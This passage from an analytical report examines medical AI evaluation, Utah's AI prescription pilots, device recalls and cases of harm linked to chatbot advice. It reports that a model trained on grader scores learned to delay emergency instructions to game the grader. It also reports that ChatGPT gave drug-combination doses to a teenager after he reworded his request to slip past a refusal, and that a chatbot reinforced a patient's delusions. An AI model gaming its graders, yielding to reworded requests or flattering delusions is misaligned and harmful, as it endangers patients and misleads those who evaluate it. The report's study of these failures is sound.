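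Adding a criterion may not be enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which graders were good at spotting false additions but little better than chance at telling an intact note from a copy with one fact removed. This weakness is serious if most severe errors are omissions. Graders did better, though not perfectly, when they checked each fact separately. Wu and colleagues' grader similarly compares each answer with a list of actions, so it should be less prone to the problem.

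In an evaluation of a system that advises on treating children, graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. The same graders had agreed with doctors when rating safety on a graded scale instead of pass or fail. Overall agreement can hide such failures when unsafe answers are rare. If 5 answers in 100 are unsafe, a grader that passes everything agrees with the doctors 95% of the time but misses all 5 unsafe answers.

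Training a model on the scores can worsen the problem, since the model gets many chances to find what the grader rewards. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and made up the lost points with extra advice. Training made its answers less appropriate by separate criteria that doctors had written. This is another example of Goodhart's law, though the study did not measure harm to patients.

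Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want an independent clinical test of any change driven by a grader. The test would compare the new version with the old one on cases not used during development. The assessors would not know which system wrote each answer or how the grader had scored it, and the team would set the passing standard in advance. Changes that are risky, widespread and hard to reverse would also need a test in clinical use. If the team revises the system in response to the results, it needs new cases, because the old ones have become part of the training process.

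These tests would slow down improvements, including safety fixes, so the proposal would require less evidence for changes that are minor and easy to undo. The case for the proposal is still provisional, because 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints and nobody has yet shown that the full procedure is practical. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, because errors that a grader can't detect won't show up in its results.

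### Newer models, and no care at all

Developers can reply that better models will solve much of this. Scores in Wu and colleagues' benchmark varied widely, which shows that the choice of system matters a great deal. There is less evidence of progress on triage. The six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested gave acceptable answers to 81.8% of the original cases, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health in January. They could not retest ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so its current performance may be different.

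A more serious reply is that many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask. Zikry argues that many Americans have to choose between AI and nothing. If so, a chatbot could make serious mistakes and still leave its users better off.

Only one of these studies makes that comparison, and only hypothetically. Wu and colleagues scored a plan of doing nothing and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model they tested. On that measure, the worst model would avoid about a third of the severe cases and the best more than nine in ten. But the score assumes someone carries out the advice. A person who can't see a doctor may also be unable to get the scan or prescription the chatbot recommends, so the benefit could be much smaller for the people in Zikry's argument. The cases also came from patients who already had a doctor.

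Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with the correct ones, and Wu and colleagues' randomised study compared doctors with and without AI. In the AMIE study, every patient had an appointment. None of the three studies tested whether a chatbot is better than no care. To test that, researchers would have to follow people who lack care, offer the chatbot to some of them at random, and count how many in each group become seriously ill.

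The answer would also depend on what people ask. Doing nothing about a kidney infection can be fatal, but a healthy person who wants to inject an untested peptide loses nothing by going without it. Neither the 37% figure nor the argument about access to care is a reason for a chatbot to help with the injection.

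## The Utah pilots of prescribing by AI

Utah's pilots involve patients who take the medicine the AI prescribes, unlike most of the chatbot experiments. The state has suspended parts of its licensing law so that Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions and Nolla Health's AI can write first prescriptions for acne. Physicians approve every prescription at the start of each pilot and are due to check only a sample by the end.

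### Renewals by Doctronic

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to its plan. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The promise also covers a physician who is named as the prescriber on a renewal but has no other part in it. The agreement doesn't give the software a licence. Patients who are harmed can still sue, and federal law still applies.

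Renewing a prescription costs the patient $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit the software's guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If they don't, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

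The original list of about 190 drugs included blood pressure tablets, cholesterol drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out *controlled substances*, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. It also left out injections, so Doctronic can't renew insulin.

Doctronic decides only whether a patient should continue on a dose that a clinician chose, whereas an insulin pump decides how much to give every five minutes. But the right dose can change. Metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, can become dangerous if a patient's kidneys fail, and renewing the old dose then does the same harm as choosing a wrong one. The pilots also test a way to decide when physicians can stop checking each action in advance, which any unsupervised dosing system would need.

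Doctronic's contract sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it goes. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. For the first phase, the contract lists three measures, which are how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for any of them.

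Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The first 12 months of the contract ended in October. By December 2026, neither the company nor the state appears to have announced the switch or a contract extension.

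### First prescriptions by Nolla

Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, because it chooses a treatment that no clinician has prescribed for the patient, but the drugs are milder. The eight creams and gels include retinoids and antibacterial treatments, as NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* explains. The pilot excludes all tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. The software can only select from treatment plans that physicians approved beforehand.

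Accounts differ on how physician review shrinks after the first 100 patients. HealthDay (2026) reports weekly reviews for 400 patients, then monthly samples. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews for 500 patients, then weekly samples. Two Utah-licensed physicians do the first reviews. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, Nolla must tell the state how often they agree with the AI and report any adverse event within 24 hours. By December 2026 the pilot was two months old, and Nolla doesn't appear to have announced that it had finished the first stage.

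In further pilots, August AI plans to renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither pilot had begun by early October, and both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) also lists a pilot by Legion and says that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part. Officials' slides for the licensing board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*) mention about 40 further proposals.

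### Five months of data

Doctronic started with little evidence about renewals. Its own scientists had compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations and reported that the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. The study covered new complaints rather than renewals, and nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

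The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician without recommending renewal, which the physician judged justified in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 65 that the reviewing physician would not yet renew, and would hold back about 87 unnecessarily in the physician's view. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is welcome in a new system.

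Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The first phase covers 250 patients, so there were probably not many more cases than that. If there had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91% would have a confidence interval from about 86% to 94%.

In the same data, at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure looks better than it is, because a second physician saw a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If a second physician had also checked the renewals that the first approved, and queried 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

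Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that no independent evaluation was planned as of March 2026. The state has since started one, but no results appear to have come out by December. In its slides for the licensing board, the state says that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair defence of the 91%, because two careful physicians will often differ over the same case.

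### What agreement can show

The rate at which physicians agreed with the AI does not measure how patients fared. The reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a physician might approve the renewal too, and the data would record agreement. An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether the physician wanted a routine cholesterol test or thought the drug might kill the patient. The state tried to correct for this by having the disagreements rated for risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page that covers about the first three months, reports that none rated above "minor-to-moderate", but Doctronic supplied the analysis.

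According to the same page, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. As in the insulin trials, finding no cases among n patients is still consistent with a true rate of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. It holds because, if the true rate is p, the chance that none of the n patients has an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

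If none of 250 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. With no events among 500 patients, it could be about 0.6%, and with none among all 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases, about 0.24%. At that rate, 100,000 users would have 240 serious events.

Even those limits hold only if someone notices every event. Doctronic must report the harms it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer six weeks after a renewal may never tell the company. And in the first phase a physician approved each renewal, so a clean record is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

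Agreement rates from small groups of prescriptions are imprecise too. Suppose a regulator lets an app move to the next stage if physicians agree with at least 95 of its first 100 prescriptions. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 95 runs from about 89% to 98%. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% would have twice as many disagreements as the regulator meant to allow, but it would still pass about 6% of the time. An app with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail 38% of the time. To be reasonably sure that the true rate was above 95%, the regulator would need agreement on at least 99 of the 100.

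A larger sample only reduces the effect of chance. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the 96% comes from those cases, chance has little effect on the figure. But the company did the testing itself, and the figure measures clinicians' agreement with the AI rather than improvement in patients' skin.

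The later phases rely on spot checks, which are poor at finding rare mistakes. If Doctronic's AI approved 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them were dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. The reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake, and the patient would already have the drug.

The software may also change between phases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals in every 1,000 requests, but it might add to the 65 renewals that a physician would have questioned. The agreement rates from the first phase would then apply to a system no longer in use.

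The state could run a randomised trial that assigns some patients to renewal by AI and others to the usual route, then counts missed doses and hospital stays. If 1% of people on the usual route went to hospital because of their medicine within 90 days and the AI raised this to 1.5%, the trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A reduction in missed doses, which is the benefit that Doctronic promises, would probably be much easier to detect.

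### The case for the pilots

People who run out of medicine often go without it. In Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic gives the example of someone with high blood pressure who can't get an appointment for three weeks, skips doses and so becomes more likely to have a stroke. The company argues that renewing a prescription takes little clinical judgement if the same tablet has worked for two years and nothing has changed.

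Utah is short of doctors. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Nolla makes a similar argument about dermatology, citing an average wait of 61 days to see a specialist and 11 counties without one. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* repeats these figures. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit, though some of the medicines cost another $50 a month.

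Supporters can also point out that in many clinics, a covering doctor approves renewals with little time for each request and may never have met the patients. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might do better. Because the release is staged, the state can stop a pilot before many people depend on it, and the contract lets officials end it at any time, for any reason.

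It is much less clear how much illness automatic renewal could prevent. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. If both figures are right, that difficulty causes about 37,500 deaths a year. But the 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, and quicker renewal doesn't help them. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh add in a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, covered in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, that people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, complicated regimens or not understanding what the drug is for.

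### The objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new interactions, so a patient nobody reassesses may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their condition has often changed. For example, a blood thinner that was right for someone last year can be dangerous once they have a stomach ulcer.

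The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because several medical professionals had vetted the plan and a physician was still approving every renewal. But a physician approves every renewal only in the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move past.

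The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It opposes automatic renewals until independent, peer-reviewed studies show that they are safe. It also warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This bias could inflate the 91% if the reviewing physicians saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds.

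In a statement quoted in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike". He later said he doubted that such tools could meet the standards doctors have to meet, a prediction that a good trial could prove wrong.

Gerke, Cohen and Parikh accept that automatic renewal may help in carefully defined settings, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Gerke thinks including drugs that need individual doses would be dangerous. She also reads federal law as requiring a licensed human to authorise a refill, a requirement that a state can't waive.

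Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in for a visit, where they may find a high blood pressure reading or an overdue cancer screening. A patient who renews by phone for a few dollars may miss these checks. The contract limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, which should reduce the number of missed checks.

### Medical records, and what the state changed

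Doctronic's AI can see which drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies, but it doesn't routinely see the medical record, which includes test results, diagnoses and hospital stays. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or give the patient a free video appointment, require it only to recommend one of these and note why a patient declined, or change nothing.

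The office chose the recommendation. A strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount they last dispensed, without a doctor's approval or the patient's full record. The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing information matters most in the long-term illnesses that Doctronic handles.

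The memorandum's main safety argument is weaker. It claims that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But the list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum itself gives as examples of drugs for which doctors need recent test results. It also calls for blood tests before Doctronic renews several other listed drugs.

Those additional rules are an improvement. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. These patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. Doctronic's AI could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and people who take prednisone long term would need regular visits. Patients on chlorthalidone, which can upset the balance of salts in the blood,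 would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The office also wanted flecainide off the list. It is one of the two drugs that increased deaths among heart attack survivors in the CAST trial. Doctors still prescribe it for some people with irregular heartbeats and otherwise healthy hearts. If one of them has a heart attack, refilling the old prescription becomes dangerous, and a pharmacy database may not show that the heart attack happened. The state did remove a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state's slides list one drug removed in total, while the Associated Press reported "several".

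Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, although Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance for the AI. The office proposed to delete the malpractice clause and to stop the limit applying to prescription renewals. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

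The contract was strict on privacy from the start. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising or "other commercial purposes", even with the names removed, although HIPAA generally allows companies to sell data that no longer identifies anyone. But the contract also includes Doctronic's plan to train the AI on clinical outcomes, and it doesn't make clear whether improving a product for sale in other states is a commercial purpose.

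The licensing board has also gained some influence. It now has a joint working group with the AI office. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The board's choice matters because Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot.

### Licences for software

Sandbox agreements are temporary, but lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills that would create a permanent way to license AI medical services. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. The institute's health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' worries about their incomes. Both doctors and the companies have a financial interest in the dispute,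 but this doesn't affect what can be concluded from the agreement rates.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would set rules for liability, insurance and billing. The institute says this is "not deregulation" and compares it to the way nurse practitioners gained authority through supervised practice. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, and clear liability would be better than the terms Doctronic started with. ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for state legislators, has a related template, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which would license the company that runs the AI. Its definition of an adverse event includes failing to refer a patient who needs more care, a failure that can easily be hidden in an agreement rate.

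Bressman also favours a form of licensing, but would require AIs, like doctors, to meet common standards before they treat anyone. Utah's officials are considering a similar scheme, in which an AI would pass a federal evaluation and then complete a "digital residency" that the state monitors. They are also considering structured clinical trials, which would provide better evidence than the present pilots.

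The Cicero template would make these systems harder to control by requiring a supermajority for any rule restricting what AI may do. The institute says this would keep decisions based on safety data and not on professional rivalry, but the requirement would also apply to restrictions based on safety data. If reports showed that AI systems were renewing blood thinners for patients with bleeding ulcers, a bare majority of the rule-makers could not take those drugs off the list.

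## Reports of harm from devices and from self-treatment

Once a device or chatbot is in general use, most new information about its dangers comes from people who notice and report injuries.

### How reports reach the regulator

In the United States, a company that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals and nursing homes also have to report such events, while doctors and patients may choose to. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

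A researcher cannot calculate a rate of harm from MAUDE alone, because it does not include how many people used each device or how many injuries went unreported. If it contains 50 reports of severe low glucose with one insulin pump and 10 with another, the first pump may be more dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users. Publicity also affects the number of reports, because people who hear about a fault are more likely to connect it with an injury they had months ago.

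Reports about AI may also include few details about what the software did. In 2024, Handley and colleagues read 429 FDA reports about AI-enabled devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and about a third contained too little information to tell. Some harms may never be reported. If an algorithm gives a patient slightly too little of a drug for ten years, there is no distinct event to report.

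A *recall* is a company's action to fix or remove a faulty product, and it may require only a software update. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its Control-IQ pump because the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin. The dosing algorithm was not at fault, but the FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April of that year.

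Recall counts include only faults that somebody found, and some of those faults harmed nobody. A company with many recalls may make worse devices than its competitors, or it may look harder for faults.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall records up to November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%).

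Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, but a recall covering five devices counted as five events, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, many of which may have been unrelated to the AI.

About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance. This is partly because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. But Lee and colleagues still found an early peak when they allowed for this. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Close monitoring is therefore most valuable just after launch.

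In one study, devices with no clinical validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI-enabled devices, found a similar link. The two studies must cover many of the same devices, so the second adds less support than an independent study would.

Better testing would plausibly have caught some of these faults before launch, but the studies can't prove it, because a company may have tested its device without the FDA summary mentioning it. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for how many patients used each device. With 100,000 users, there are far more chances to find a fault than with 100. Differences in the number of users may also help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92%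 of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest this gap may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly.

The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. This could be a serious gap for AI, since a company can change an algorithm overnight without touching the device.

### When a glucose sensor is wrong

On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they could give readings that were too low. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* classifies the recall as the most serious type. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the recall covered about 3 million sensors. It gives an earlier count of more than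 700 injuries, about 60 of them in the United States, and says none of the deaths occurred there.

Dividing 3 million by 860 gives about one serious injury for every 3,500 sensors, but this is not the risk to a user. A sensor lasts about two weeks, so one person may have worn several. Many of the recalled sensors probably worked properly or had not been worn yet. Some injuries will have gone unreported, and a death associated with a faulty sensor may have had another cause.

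A wrong reading can harm people who dose themselves by hand. Suppose a woman's glucose is 165 milligrams per decilitre but her sensor shows 65. She eats something sugary and skips her insulin, which both raise her glucose further. If the sensor keeps reading low, she may do the same the next day. The FDA describes errors of this kind in its notice but doesn't say how many of the injured people used a closed-loop system.

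In a closed loop, the same fault can change the dose without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low and the pump uses Control-IQ's thresholds. When the wearer's glucose is steady at 170, the pump forecasts 110 and reduces the background insulin. When it is steady at 125, the pump forecasts 65 and stops the insulin. The loop will tend to hold glucose about 60 higher than its designers intended, while its records show excellent time in range.

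The opposite error becomes dangerous sooner. If the sensor reads 100 too high and the true level is 90, the pump forecasts 190. It then gives 60% of the insulin needed to bring 190 down to 110, which lowers the wearer's true level by 48, to 42. A level that low can cause confusion or a seizure. The low-glucose cut-off at 70 doesn't help, because it relies on the same sensor as the dose, and that sensor now reads 142.

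Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings in 2024. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) mentions two injuries and, at the time, no deaths. In a later recall, Abbott told patients to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the readings didn't match how they felt. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't protect someone who is asleep.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

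Misleading measurements can also hide the effects of self-treatment. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him in hospital against his will.

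The man had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for health. As an experiment, he decided to remove chloride from his diet, and for three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much of it causes psychosis. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

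His chloride reading was well above normal, even though he had been avoiding chloride for months. The laboratory's test also responds to bromide, so the reading had included bromide as if it were chloride. A system that adjusted his diet using that reading would have recommended even less chloride.

The poisoning and the recovery are well documented, but the chatbot's part is known only from the patient's account. He told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors, who never saw the conversation, think the answer probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. They don't report whether he had told the chatbot that he planned to eat the substitute.

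The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but it can't show what he read, because ChatGPT's answers vary and the doctors could only guess which version he had used.

### A death after 18 months of advice

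Much more is known about the conversations that Sam Nelson, a Californian student, had with ChatGPT before he died on 31 May 2025, aged 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on 18 months of his chat logs, which his mother gave to reporters. The toxicology report found that he died from a combination of alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Together they had probably suppressed his breathing.

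When Nelson first asked about kratom, in November 2023, ChatGPT refused to answer. Later it suggested amounts of various drugs and praised his plan to take more cough syrup for a stronger effect. In February 2025 it told him that combining Xanax with cannabis wasn't safe. After he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific advice on combining them.

On the night he died, Nelson asked whether Xanax would relieve nausea caused by kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants, such as alcohol, but it also suggested an amount. In the messages that SFGATE quotes, it didn't ask whether he had been drinking. Nelson had been, and SFGATE says he therefore did not follow the advice. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend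 any amount of Xanax to someone using kratom.

OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's safety training can weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT could also draw on information stored from Nelson's earlier chats. The triage experiments tested single messages, so they could not have detected a change that developed over months of use.

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), they allege that the company skipped necessary safety tests to release GPT-4o sooner, and that the chatbot used its memory of their son's drug use to personalise its recommendations. They want the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI says Nelson used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care.

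CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that the lawsuit alleges ChatGPT told Nelson it was safe to combine kratom and Xanax. The messages from his last night are more ambiguous because they include a warning, but the lawsuit may also rely on other conversations.

SFGATE published only excerpts, so outsiders can't judge how typical they are. Even the complete logs couldn't show when Nelson took each drug that night, or whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had refused to help. A refusal might have stopped him, or he might have looked for an answer on a forum. When ChatGPT refused in 2023, he replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the chat.

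### Other recent cases

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. They reproduce parts of his conversations, so other doctors can check their interpretation, unlike in the bromide case. They concluded that drugs triggered the illness, but it is unclear how much worse the chatbot made it.

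Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* describes a lawsuit involving Scott Winters, 55, who had life-threatening blood clots in his lungs. Winters claims that ChatGPT assessed his symptoms wrongly and that its advice kept him from seeking treatment until it was almost too late.

People who inject drugs bought online face dangers even with correct advice about the dose. Cowling (2026), in *Fake peptide alert after patient suffers torn oesophagus*, reports that the Australian regulator warned about counterfeit versions of retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug. *Online-Sourced Retatrutide Complicating Impending Diabetic Ketoacidosis* describes a man with type 1 diabetes who became seriously ill soon after injecting a product sold as retatrutide. He had also missed insulin and had a bacterial gut infection, and nobody tested what the product contained.

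An injury that follows an obvious dosing error may still have another cause. *Angioedema After Accidental Semaglutide Dosing Error* describes a patient who accidentally injected ten times the intended dose of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, which a pharmacy had mixed, and then had swelling under the skin. That dose was still within the range doctors prescribe for weight loss, so the reaction may have come from another ingredient or a contaminant.

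Human prescribers also make serious dosing errors. HealthDay's *Telehealth Booms As Demand For GLP-1s Surges* (2026) describes Karleigh McClain, whose online clinic instructed her to inject nearly nine times the usual starting dose of semaglutide. She thought the dose looked too high and asked about it, but a company representative told her it was correct. She was in hospital within a day of the injection. A fair judgement of AI advice has to compare it with the care people actually get, which can include errors like this one.

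### What surveys of peptide users can show

Case reports can't show how many people take dosing advice from AI. Sunlight.com, a telehealth company that sells weight-loss care, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and reported that 75.5% of peptide users do. The company has an interest in making unsupervised use look dangerous, but that doesn't mean its figures are wrong.

Chain Drug Review's *Buying outside the pharmacy* reproduces Sunlight's press release, which doesn't explain how the company found its participants. If it recruited them online, people who often use AI may have been more likely to take part. About 62% had got peptides from a doctor or other licensed provider, so the sample doesn't represent people who inject untested substances on their own.

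In the same survey, 16% of all participants had gone to an emergency room or urgent care because of a reaction. Among those who had bought from social media sellers, 45% had done so, or about 65 of 145 people. That leaves roughly 95 of the other 855, or 11%. Part of the gap may exist because people who buy this way use more products or take more risks in general.

None of this shows that advice from AI hurt anyone. Even if the 160 people who needed care were no more likely than the rest to have consulted AI, about 121 of them would have consulted it. The press release doesn't compare reactions in people who did and didn't ask AI. It also doesn't report what the AI answered, whether people followed the advice, or whether they asked before or after they felt ill. Sunlight's medical adviser, Angela Tran, says that emergency doctors are often treating contamination rather than a wrong dose.

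Of the participants who had told their doctor about their peptide use, 78.8% had also asked AI about dosing, a slightly higher share than in the whole sample.

In a survey for Sermo's *Barometer 45*, 48% of doctors said that a patient had told them in the past year about using unapproved peptides. This is weak evidence of how many patients use them, because one patient is enough for a doctor to answer yes. If each doctor sees 1,000 patients a year, 48% of doctors could answer yes even if only about one patient in 1,500 mentioned using them.

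The small study of people who injected a mannequin and could consult AI is more direct evidence of danger, because researchers watched them make mistakes. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made their technique better or worse.

### People who built their own insulin systems

The best evidence for self-treatment comes from people with type 1 diabetes. In 2013 Dana Lewis, an American who feared sleeping through her glucose sensor's alarm, worked with Scott Leibrand to make a louder one. They added a forecast of her glucose and then let the software control her insulin pump. In early 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS, about a year and a half before the FDA approved the first commercial hybrid closed loop.

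OpenAPS sensibly limited each change in the background flow of insulin to half an hour, so if the software crashed or lost contact, the pump soon went back to the wearer's preset rates. Anyone could read the code, and users who found a fault could report it to everyone else.

In 2021 Lum and colleagues published a study of 558 adults and children who were starting to use Loop, another home-built system. Over six months, the average time they spent in the target blood sugar range rose from 67% to 73%. Episodes of severe low blood sugar fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 people per year.

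The reported fall in severe lows probably overstates Loop's effect. The study had no comparison group, and the earlier rate depended on what participants remembered from the previous three months. Some may have started using Loop because those months had gone badly, in which case they would probably have improved anyway. The participants also had better glucose control than most people with diabetes before they began. But the CREATE trial, which did have a comparison group, later found a clear gain in time in range with a similar system. In 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop, based partly on the observational study.

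In 2019 the FDA warned about a case in which a person's home-built insulin delivery system used unofficial software to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values. The values were repeatedly too high, so the system gave too much insulin, and the person needed medical treatment.

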